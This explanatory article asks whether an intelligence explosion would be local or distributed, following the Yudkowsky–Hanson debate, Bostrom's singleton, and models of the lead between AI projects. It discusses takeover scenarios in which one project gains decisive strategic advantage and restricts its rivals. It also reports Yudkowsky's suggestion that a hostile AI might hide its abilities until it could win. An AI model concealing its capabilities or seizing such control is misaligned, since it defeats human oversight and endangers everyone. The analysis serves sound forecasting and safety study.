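# Local and distributed intelligence explosions: would one AI project pull ahead, or a whole economy advance together?

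## What is the difference between a local and a distributed intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. His argument concerns one machine and its successors, and does not settle who ends up with the gains. The explosion is local if a single project makes most of the gains and keeps them. It is distributed if most of any project's gains come from others, through trade, publication or copying.

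*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the two cases and calls the distributed one "global". When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, announced the paper online, he described the choice as one between a one-project FOOM and a whole-economy FOOM. "FOOM" is a nickname for the intelligence explosion that came from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the same question.

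Both kinds of explosion depend on what he calls cognitive reinvestment, which means using gains in intelligence to produce further gains. He borrows the number k from nuclear physics and uses it for the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. The process sustains itself if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. A k above 1 guarantees growth but doesn't determine its speed. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

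An intelligence explosion could happen within one project or across a whole industry. Suppose each improvement makes 1.2 others possible on average. If 0.2 of those are in the project that found it and 1.0 are elsewhere, the industry as a whole accelerates, but any one project would stall if cut off from the rest. If all 1.2 are in the project that found it, that project can accelerate alone while everyone else makes no progress.

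### Why the leading nation is not ever further ahead

Yudkowsky opens his discussion of locality, in Section 3.9 of the paper, by asking why the economy with the most knowledge doesn't pull further ahead of the runner-up every year. Many models of rapid economic growth assume increasing returns on knowledge, which means that the more a society knows, the faster it learns more. If that is right, the leader's advantage should keep growing.

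Yudkowsky answers that knowledge spreads across borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, so China's output was doubling every nine years and Australia's every twenty-three. China was growing faster because it could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already paid to produce, not because it was better at inventing.

His contrasting case is the hominids, the branch of the apes that led to humans. They drew further and further ahead of chimpanzees because hominid mutations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Better brains may well have raised the returns on further brain improvements, but that feedback alone would not have opened the gap. Viruses can occasionally carry a gene between species, but almost no genes passed from hominids to other primates. If useful genes had kept spreading that way, the other primates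 would have advanced too.

Nations and species differ in many ways besides how much they exchange with one another, so comparing them illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure its strength. Still, the comparison shows that compounding progress gives a front-runner a growing lead only if the front-runner's discoveries don't spread to its rivals.

### The two extremes, condition by condition

Yudkowsky then sketches an explosion with such a border and an explosion without one, and pushes each as far as it will go.

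| Condition | Extremely local | Extremely distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility of designs | AI systems differ so much that relearning from a dataset is easier than trading learned content | Successful techniques have driven out most rival designs, so systems trade code and algorithms freely |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little of their research | Selling an innovation to many buyers pays far better than hoarding it, so few stay secret |
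| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of improvements | A basic algorithmic advance that only the leader has, then the leader's work on itself | The economy of other AI systems, and academic publication |
| A large mind | Stays unified as its hardware grows | Splits, for lack of internal bandwidth, into parts with goals of their own |
| Size of leads | A late spike in ability turns a lead of days into a gulf | Small throughout: when one project has 90% of a solution, another has 88% |
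| Catch-up | The leader can shut down or restrict its rivals | Laggards grow faster on cheap knowledge, and leaders neither eliminate nor absorb them |
| End state | One agency in charge of everything | Much trade and no global coordination |

The conditions need not occur together, as Yudkowsky points out. For instance, a few secretive projects could use nearly interchangeable designs, and a single theft or defection might then undo much of their secrecy. The 2008 debate over locality was partly about whether AI projects would trade their improvements.

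A project can lead in time or in capability. Its time lead is how long ago it was where the runner-up is now, and its capability lead is how much more it can do than the runner-up at the same moment. If ability doubles once a year, a project seven days ahead is about 1% more capable, which hardly anyone would notice. If ability doubles every day, the same seven days make it 128 times as capable. In the local scenario, a spike like this comes late in the process, when the AI reaches superintelligence or solves the scientific problems that stand between it and molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The rival is only a week away from the same spike, but Yudkowsky supposes that the leader could use that week to shut the rival down, confine it or limit its growth.

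Yudkowsky calls the end state of a local explosion a "singleton", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A distributed explosion might therefore also end in a singleton, if the many parties to it found a way to bind themselves. Yudkowsky pairs "distributed" with "no global coordination" to describe an extreme case, but a distributed explosion doesn't have to lack global coordination.

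For the distributed end state, he points to Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter about interstellar colonists a million years from now. Hanson assumes that their technology has stopped improving and is almost equally available to all. Competition at the edge of the colonised region leaves the front-runners few resources for luxuries, because anyone who indulges in them falls behind. The chapter describes life without coordination, rather than forecasting how AI companies would behave.

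### Why very high returns favour a single project

A fast enough intelligence explosion would be local almost regardless of other factors. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an extreme example that he doesn't himself believe. Suppose a simple trick gives whoever finds it superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds later. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds. The number of projects and the similarity of their designs make no difference, because nothing has time to spread between them.

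The finder also wouldn't sell the discovery, because with returns this high, using it privately is worth more than selling it. Staying silent for five seconds and then controlling everything would be worth more than a billion dollars paid within one second. In an ordinary market, by contrast, an inventor gains more by selling to thousands of customers than by private use, much as a novelist gains more from selling a book than from keeping the manuscript.

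Yudkowsky allows one exception. If sufficiently large minds must split into quarrelling parts, no single agency would come out on top even here. He doubts that they must, and thinks the idea projects human rivalries onto machines. He argues that people have selfish preferences for evolutionary reasons, whereas the cells of one brain, or the members of an insect colony with a shared genetic fate, have no comparable trouble working together.

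The example depends on a project being able to exploit a discovery before anyone else makes the same one. A project that needs only five seconds will almost always manage this. If exploitation takes two years and the nearest rival is three months behind, the example no longer applies, and the other conditions in the table matter again. The example shows that high enough returns would make an intelligence explosion local, but not that returns will be that high.

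### What Yudkowsky expected, and what he conceded

Yudkowsky leans towards the local scenario, mainly because he expects returns on cognitive reinvestment large enough to outweigh his uncertainty about other factors. A lesser reason, which could go out of date, is that AI designs in 2013 were too different for projects to trade many parts.

Hanson had argued that it would, because success would thin out the many experimental designs and leave a few compatible ones. Chess gave this some support. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, was rated at roughly 2,700 on the Elo scale of chess strength, and its hardware could do 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power, and a player with a 500-point lead takes roughly 95% of the available points. Yudkowsky observed that chess algorithms had improved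 especially fast since programmers began to publish their source code, and he accepted that sharing had sped up progress. The ratings show only that the algorithms improved, and his evidence that sharing helped is the timing. He still counted chess as evidence against his own view, and wrote that together with Hanson's argument it had moved him "significantly" towards finding the distributed scenario thinkable.

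He also raised the possibility that the two outcomes are close enough for policy to decide which one happens. If the explosion would be distributed by default, but only narrowly, a well-meaning project with enough extra funding, computing power and talent might gain a large enough advantage over its less careful competitors to become a singleton. Which of those inputs mattered most would depend on whether better algorithms or more hardware gave the larger advantage. The project would start at a disadvantage, because its builders would need time to prove that each self-modification was safe before letting the AI adopt it.

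Yudkowsky had a stake in the answer. Later in the paper he lists "local or global" among the open questions, and adds that he is less curious about the natural course of events because he intends to build an AI that undergoes a local explosion regardless. He planned to bring about the outcome he forecast, which is a reason to judge the forecast by its arguments and give little weight to his confidence in it.

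### Who takes part, and what it means for safety

Yudkowsky thinks that even in a distributed intelligence explosion, humans might get none of the gains. In his scenario, AI systems pass improvements to one another, but a new algorithm for thinking can't be installed in a human brain, which has no port to receive it and whose neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. He compares humanity to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital, so it can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbours boom.

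Even if somebody found a way to upgrade human brains, upgrading another machine would probably be a better investment. Yudkowsky compares this to sneaking into North Korea to open a convenience store, which a determined trader could do, but only out of concern for North Koreans and not for profit. Humans may also be left out of agreements between AI systems, which may be able to inspect each other's source code to confirm that a partner will keep its word. Humans can't offer that assurance. Even without gaining ability or bargaining power, people who own machines could grow rich for as long as property law still bound the machines.

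The two scenarios therefore place different demands on AI safety efforts. Yudkowsky's goal is "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose builders have given it stable preferences that serve human values. A local explosion is winner-take-all, so the outcome depends on whichever project is in front. That project has to be good enough at safety, but not necessarily better than its rivals. Yudkowsky believes the threshold is sharp, and compares it to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like the person you wanted.

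In a distributed explosion, partial success would still be valuable. One Friendly AI among a million cooperating systems would mean one millionth of the universe put to uses that people value, which he considers a great deal of matter and energy. Somebody would still have to solve the technical problem before the explosion began, and higher returns would leave less time to do it. The estimate also depends heavily on the systems cooperating. If they competed as they do on Hanson's frontier, an AI that spent resources on human welfare would have less left to compete with, and its share could shrink.

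### Local or distributed is not the same question as fast or slow

People often treat whether an intelligence explosion would be local and whether it would be fast as one question, perhaps because Yudkowsky's best-known scenario is both. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that one project would outrun everybody else, but grants that smarter machines may greatly speed up the growth of the whole economy. In the "local explosion" he finds implausible, one machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, goes within weeks from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world.

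That scenario is both fast and local. Hanson's work gives an example of an explosion that is fast but distributed. The world economy has been doubling about every fifteen years, and in the frontier chapter Hanson reads earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, as a hint that it might come to double every two weeks. This could happen without anyone being far ahead.

In 2014, Hanson expected ordinary software to advance slowly, through the work of many teams. Teams improve their programs piece by piece, sell access to the results and build on what others sell. The accumulated software may rival human abilities after some centuries, which is too slow to call an explosion.

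The last combination is slow and local, as the rise of humans was. By Hanson's figures, early humans took a quarter of a million years to double their numbers, yet chimpanzees never caught up. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) proposed an AI version in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, though it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. In his scenario, progress runs at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, over several years and across many projects. The leading project uses everyone's public discoveries and withholds its own until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. Kokotajlo later found a mistake and withdrew the main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from the public pool, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does,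 and its time lead shrinks. He still thought the outcome fairly likely if one company did about 30% of the relevant research.

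## Would improvements spread between projects or stay where they are made?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this question for several weeks on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought the closest real example was the laboratory of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He was years ahead of almost everyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his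 team dispersed. In Hanson's view, an effective tool usually requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case differed from AI in how directly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor. Engelbart's tools didn't change his researchers' brains, whereas an AI that improves its own code improves the system that will make the next improvements. Engelbart's failure shows that a head start in self-improving tools isn't enough by itself to pull ahead, but we can't infer from it what happens when the tools do the research.

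### Apples and architectures

Yudkowsky made his main case for locality on 3 December 2008, starting from how AI programmers worked at the time. Someone writing a chess program could download a database of past games, but couldn't buy what another program had learned from those games and plug it into their own. He called this learned material "cognitive content" and argued that it would be hard to trade even between very similar machines.

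Suppose two AIs run identical code, and each sees an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple, stores it in its own way, and builds further ideas on it. An idea copied from one AI to the other would therefore refer to concepts that the receiver has stored differently. The AIs could start a translation dictionary by looking at one apple together and matching the concepts it activates, but that would take a good deal of work, and far more if they had different designs. It would usually be easier to give the second AI the raw examples and let it learn for itself, and this relearning gets cheaper as computing does.

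He thought the same barrier applied to changes in code, since an AI can modify its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. He allowed that programmers might design a family of AIs to trade with one another, and that a very general insight, such as a new algorithm for a task that many minds perform, might be worth selling. But in 2008 only a few algorithms had caught on widely.

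Yudkowsky also argued that to use one of these general insights, an AI has to understand what the algorithm is for and rebuild it inside its own design. An AI that can do this can already do AI research, and he expected that ability to set off the explosion. So a distributed explosion would require many AIs to reach the level of AI researchers before any one of them took off. Below that level, he argued, AIs couldn't trade improvements, and the gains would stay where they were made.

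The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the AIs themselves must trade improvements. Human engineers can read about a rival's method, understand it and rebuild it in a different system long before any machine can. If they do this routinely, improvements spread early, and several projects may reach automated research at about the same time.

### Content, architecture and twenty insights

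Hanson answered three days later that Yudkowsky was mistaking a feature of a young field for a permanent one. New technologies begin in many styles (Hanson's examples include steam-powered cars and mail sent by pneumatic tube) and then settle on a few. People find out what works, then stay with it because there are advantages to using what everyone else uses. In Hanson's view, the researchers Yudkowsky had met at conferences were visionaries, who always take incompatible approaches, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources.

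Hanson had already given a historical reason to expect small gaps. Earth's surviving form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors.

On 7 December Hanson reduced the disagreement to two terms, a system's "content", meaning its small modular features, and its "architecture", meaning its most important and least modular features. He counted as content both facts and anything inside the architecture that helps a system direct its attention well, such as a sense of which patterns to look for.

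If progress comes mostly from content, and developers follow common standards, then a module that one team writes will work in everyone's systems. Each addition to this shared stock of modules makes the next ones easier, so the whole AI sector may grow very fast. A project that cut itself off would have only its own additions to build on. But a deep change in architecture can improve everything in a system at once, and a rival with a different design can't simply add it. This is why Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He doubted that architecture is powerful enough, and architectural insights frequent enough, for one project to leave the rest behind.

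Hanson then imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so gives the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this would still be "nowhere near enough" for a tiny, unnoticed project to overtake the entire world. That would take many more insights, or much stronger ones. The project also gets the full advantage only if it keeps all twenty insights to itself. If rivals learn ten of them, its advantage over those rivals falls to a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand.

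Hanson asked whether natural selection had ever found anything like this sequence, and he and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from the human brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's and that four chimpanzees don't add up to one person, so something other than size must matter a great deal. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson takes the opposite view, that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a clear difference in architecture. We can't tell from either view how often AI researchers will find large improvements.

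### Out-innovating everyone else at once

Hanson wrote his 2014 post in reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which treats a single dominant project as a likely result of an intelligence explosion. His new, simpler objection was that the rest of the world is also trying as hard as it can to improve software. To pull ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson couldn't see where that advantage would come from.

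Suppose a project has one ten-thousandth of the world's capacity for improving software. To keep pace with the rest of the world combined, it must get about 10,000 times as much out of each researcher and each computer. If better software doubles the speed of research both inside and outside the project, the project gains no ground. For it to pull ahead through self-improvement, the feedback from better software to faster research must be much stronger inside the project than outside.

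Hanson also thought that a project that hid its improvements would have less money to grow on, because it would have nothing to sell. The lost revenue would matter, but the project could still learn from what others publish, as the leader does in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario.

This argument rests on Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of mental tools. He argued that a system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a project the size of the one that built the first nuclear weapons could not improve so many. He drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, in which he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

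He did allow one route to a sudden lead, through brain emulation (a software copy of a scanned human brain). An emulation is of little use until it works properly, so the first team to finish one might gain a lot at once. He expected no such jump from ordinary software, which is useful at every stage of its development.

### How much is the rest of the world worth?

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) offers the best material for a reply to Hanson. In it, Yudkowsky argues that human research gains very little from extra researchers. If so, all the other projects combined would be a weaker competitor to a single project than their size suggests.

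One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people. About five thousand of them voted on a typical move, and four young stars coordinated the team. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves. By Yudkowsky's count, one brain with about 10^14 connections had beaten a group with nearly 10^18. The players could exchange only words, and no strong player could copy their skill into the others. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kasparov was apparently reading the team's online discussions during the game.

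Yudkowsky thinks science has the same problem. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet his impression is that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If that is because problems get harder as fields mature, or because discoveries have to come one after another, a thousand copies of an AI would run into the same limit. But the cause may instead be that people need decades of schooling, communicate slowly, work part of the day and defend old theories until they retire. An AI would avoid most of these limitations. Yudkowsky favours the explanations based on human limitations, but notes that the sociology of science isn't his field.

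He also estimates that humanity's seven billion brains together perform roughly 10^26 operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, most scientists don't work on AI, and AI researchers repeat much of one another's thinking. He therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective thinking power as civilisation applies to AI.

This does lower the bar Hanson set, because a project needn't be 10,000 times as productive to match the rest of the world if the world gets little from its numbers. Poor human teamwork explains how AI could outperform people, but a rival project with a similar AI would escape the same inefficiencies, so they give one project an edge over the others only while it alone has such an AI. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson habitually replaces the lone AI in any scenario with many AIs of about equal ability. He finds it less useful to ask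 what would happen then, because he expects a local explosion, but that assumes the point Hanson disputes.

Yudkowsky's low opinion of large groups also affected his view of who would develop human-level AI first. The essay *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticises his apparent belief that an organisation as small as his own could do so before Google or the US Department of Defense. It quotes him as saying in 2011 that when governments try to develop AI, nothing happens.

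### What deep learning did to the predictions

Events have mostly supported Hanson's view on sharing. By 2023, neural networks had replaced most of the varied approaches that Yudkowsky saw in 2008, and much of the field had adopted a single design, the transformer. A better transformer can help with speech, images and text. Developers also routinely reuse what a network has learned. They have built many other tools on the internal representations of BERT, a language model from Google, and have adapted language models to handle images. They have even combined two versions of an image generator by averaging their parameters.

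The apple story is partly right. Averaging generally works only when both networks were developed from the same partly trained one. Language models trained separately from the start have no comparably easy way to share what they know, and companies that want a better model have mostly trained a new one on data, as Yudkowsky said they would. One model can learn to imitate another's answers, but this doesn't transfer the internal concepts. So methods have spread much more easily than learned content. Methods probably matter more for locality, since a rival with the method, the data and the computers can train an equal model. Engineers carried the methods between projects, so the spread didn't have to wait for AIs that could do AI research.

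Hanson's predictions about how machines would acquire content turned out badly. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote out common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements, eventually some 25 million of them. He expected serious AI projects to import it, but they didn't. By 2011 he accepted that Cyc might contain too little content, or the wrong sort. He had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and large language models come close to doing that. In his defence, he had insisted that an AI would need to inherit human knowledge in bulk, and these models are trained on a large part of everything people have written.

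The game of Go provides evidence for the opposite view. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as proof that accumulated human knowledge was worth little. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without such knowledge. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a far more complicated game with hidden information, did start from records of human matches.

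Yudkowsky was right about generality. He had argued that nobody would get human-like performance at a job like biology research without a mind that could learn many other jobs, just as no economy can make only toasters. Hanson's scenario, as Yudkowsky understood it, had many specialised AIs that matched a person only in combination. Today's leading models are generalists. A company with a general model needn't buy every skill from a specialist, which removes one reason for AI projects to depend on each other. But several companies can each train a generalist, so generality doesn't produce a single leader.

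He badly underestimated how much computing power AI would need. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the day, or even one from 1996, could run a mind as capable as a human's. But AlexNet, the image-recognition network behind the breakthrough of 2012, depended on graphics chips that made a much larger network practical, and from then until 2020 the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months. A small language model can run on a laptop once trained, but training the best models takes enormous machines. This makes an unnoticed team in a basement less likely to pull ahead. It also favours a few rich organisations over a broad economy of small traders, an outcome neither man had argued for.

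The number of insights is harder to judge. In 2011 Yudkowsky thought that about ten might separate the AI of the day from human-level AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described its model GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view. One can equally describe GPT-4 as much the same simple design as GPT-3 with far more computing power, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's. Under either description, a project is unlikely to hold a secret that no other project has, because a single team is unlikely to find all of a hundred small improvements first, and rivals with enough money can match an increase in scale.

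In September 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had described when arguing with Hanson. He took this to mean that reality could be more extreme than his own forecasts, and he thought GPT-3's generality had left Hanson further from the truth than he was. His admission concerns how fast AI improves and how widely its abilities extend, and both could surprise everyone even if methods spread from company to company.

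### Where the two men stand now

Hanson still expects the economy as a whole to shift to faster growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later restatement of his views, quotes him as expecting a transition within the next few centuries that lasts about a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months or faster. He explains the steadiness of past growth with the same argument he used against UberTool, that single innovations are usually tiny next to the world economy.

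Yudkowsky's recent warnings put less weight on how far ahead anyone is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares published in 2025, directs its warning at "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped in *AI Ethics: If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*). The warning applies whether the next group is a week or ten years behind. The title does imply that one such system would be enough to defeat everybody else, which is easier to believe of a project far in front than of one AI among many equals.

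## When does a small lead become a decisive one?

How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on how fast all the projects are moving. Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the length of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the time leads in earlier technology races. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. Leads in such races have mostly run from a few months to a few years. Bostrom thinks closer surveillance may shorten these leads but not eliminate them, because one team may find a better approach and a rival can need months to switch to it, even while watching the leader closely.

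If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started, whereas over decades several projects will probably go through it side by side. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome, and two projects that overlap can still end up far apart in capability. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months early. Its AI takes nine months to start doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become a superintelligence. When the leader finishes, a rival progressing at the same pace is still three months from reaching the first of these milestones.

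A lead becomes decisive when it gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to dominate the world. A singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, follows only if the leader uses that advantage. From 1945 to 1949 the United States alone had nuclear weapons, and it didn't try to impose a world government by force. Bostrom suggests that people in a strong position hold back because they dislike staking everything on one gamble, care less about each further gain, and have to keep a large organisation in agreement. He doubts that these reasons would restrain an AI. Kokotajlo adds that a human project with such an advantage might use it only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

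### Would weaker AI change the world first?

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the idea that superintelligence would arrive in an otherwise ordinary world. He expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, more than twice China's growth rate in 2013.

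Christiano argues that anyone who can build a very powerful system could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the worse one would have been almost as useful. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will therefore come before one that is excellent at it. By the time the excellent one exists, rival developers, armies and governments will have strong AI too. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his later debate with Yudkowsky.

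Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. The essay gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky also expects regulators to keep weaker systems out of much of the economy, and he thinks an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it could win. In either case, people could not rely on world output for a warning. Finally, he argues that some inventions have no useful weaker version. Nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb before the first one, and apes had no smaller space programme before humans built theirs.

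Christiano responds to the ape example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so it left large, easy gains unused. AI companies are looking for those gains and will take each one as soon as they find it.

Yudkowsky's points about regulation and concealment are good reasons not to rely on economic output as a warning sign, but they have little bearing on whether one project would pull ahead. Regulators may delay self-driving cars for years even if the second-best AI project stays three months behind the best.

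### Hoarding during a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's forecast of a gradual takeoff for the sake of argument, and describes a scenario in which one project still wins by hoarding its discoveries. He supports this with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and the takeoff moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

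Kokotajlo thought a company could keep such a lead. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. DeepMind had never made a profit when he wrote, yet its parent company kept funding it, so a project doesn't need to sell its discoveries to survive. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaking abroad, but keeping secrets is much harder for a whole economy than for one company. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could take over the world at 30% or more.

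He later realized that he had mistakenly treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in time. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Ideas from the public pool act like a strong wind pushing both cars, so the distance may still grow a little while the gap in seconds shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

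Even with this correction, we don't know how much a given time lead matters. That depends on how the cars accelerate, because their acceleration determines how the distance between them grows.

### The size of the lead between two identical projects

Economists who model automated AI research usually start from the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times a project's software doubles in quality when its research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce more than doubles the software's quality, so each doubling comes sooner than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer.

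Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the growth of software quality A as proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. In the simplest case, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, so λ is 1 and the equation becomes

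dA/dt = c × A^(2 − 1/r)

where c is a constant. Take two projects that both follow this equation with the same c and the same r. The second is a time L behind, and nothing passes between them. The second project's software is then always exactly as good as the first's was L ago.

When r is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. If software improves threefold a year and L is three months, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable. When r is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. At r = 0.5, for example, software improves by the same amount every month, so a project twelve months in is a third better than one nine months in. After five years, the same three-month lead makes the leader only 5% better.

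When r is above 1, the formula diverges, which means that it reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a simple example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double their own speed in two years, then again in one year, then in six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Let R be the time the leader has left before that date. Its software is then proportional to R^(−r/(r−1)). The rival has R + L left, so the capability lead is

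((R + L)/R)^(r/(r−1))

With r = 1.5 and a constant time lead of L = 3 months, the leader is about twice as capable as the follower when R is twelve months, 8 times as capable when R is three months, and 64 times as capable when R is one month. A lower r puts the date further off but doesn't reduce the capability lead at a given R. For the same starting growth rate, the wait is twice as long at r = 1.2 as at r = 1.5.

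A leading project pulls further ahead in relative terms only if the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. People who expect the first project to win, however, often say that compounding progress must widen any gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and describes it as the view that progress compounds exponentially once AI automates research, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

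### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The formula must fail before R reaches zero, because nothing real becomes infinite. Ord shows that it may fail early. The next AI can't contribute until it has been trained and tested, so each turn of the feedback loop takes some time. If that time has any fixed minimum, growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so a rival a few months behind still falls further back in ability, and Ord lists a winner-take-all outcome among the dangers. But if each turn takes three months, a three-month lead is a lead of one generation of AI. The size of that advantage depends on how much ability one generation adds, and a 64-fold increase would make it very large.

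Copying keeps the projects close only if it speeds up along with everything else. Suppose the rival can always copy whatever the leader had two weeks ago, so that two weeks replaces three months in the formula. At r = 1.5 and R = 1 month, this cuts the lead from 64 times to about 3.4 times, but the lead is back up to 8 times when R falls to two weeks.

A ceiling on progress matters more, because the leader stops when it reaches the best software its chips allow, and the rival reaches the same level three months later. The capability lead grows, peaks and disappears, so it decides the outcome only if the leader does something irreversible in the meantime. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models a ceiling by letting r fall to zero as software approaches its limit. Forethought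 guesses that, before reaching this limit, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient than the first AI that can fully automate AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

The two projects also have to be identical, and they rarely are. If the leader has twelve months left and its rival is three months behind, the rival needs to progress only 25% faster at any given level of software to finish on the same day. More chips or better researchers could easily make that much difference, and with any larger advantage the rival would finish first.

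### Is r above 1?

Chan and colleagues report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r, which fall between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. But for two of the three branches, the 90% interval includes values well below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that if software now doubles every four and a half months, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided r stayed constant and nothing else slowed progress. If two identical projects followed that path three months apart, the leader would start about 1.5 times as capable as the other and be about 11 times as capable by the time progress was ten times faster. This lead in efficiency would be equivalent to having 11 times as many AI researchers on the same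 chips, without each being 11 times as clever.

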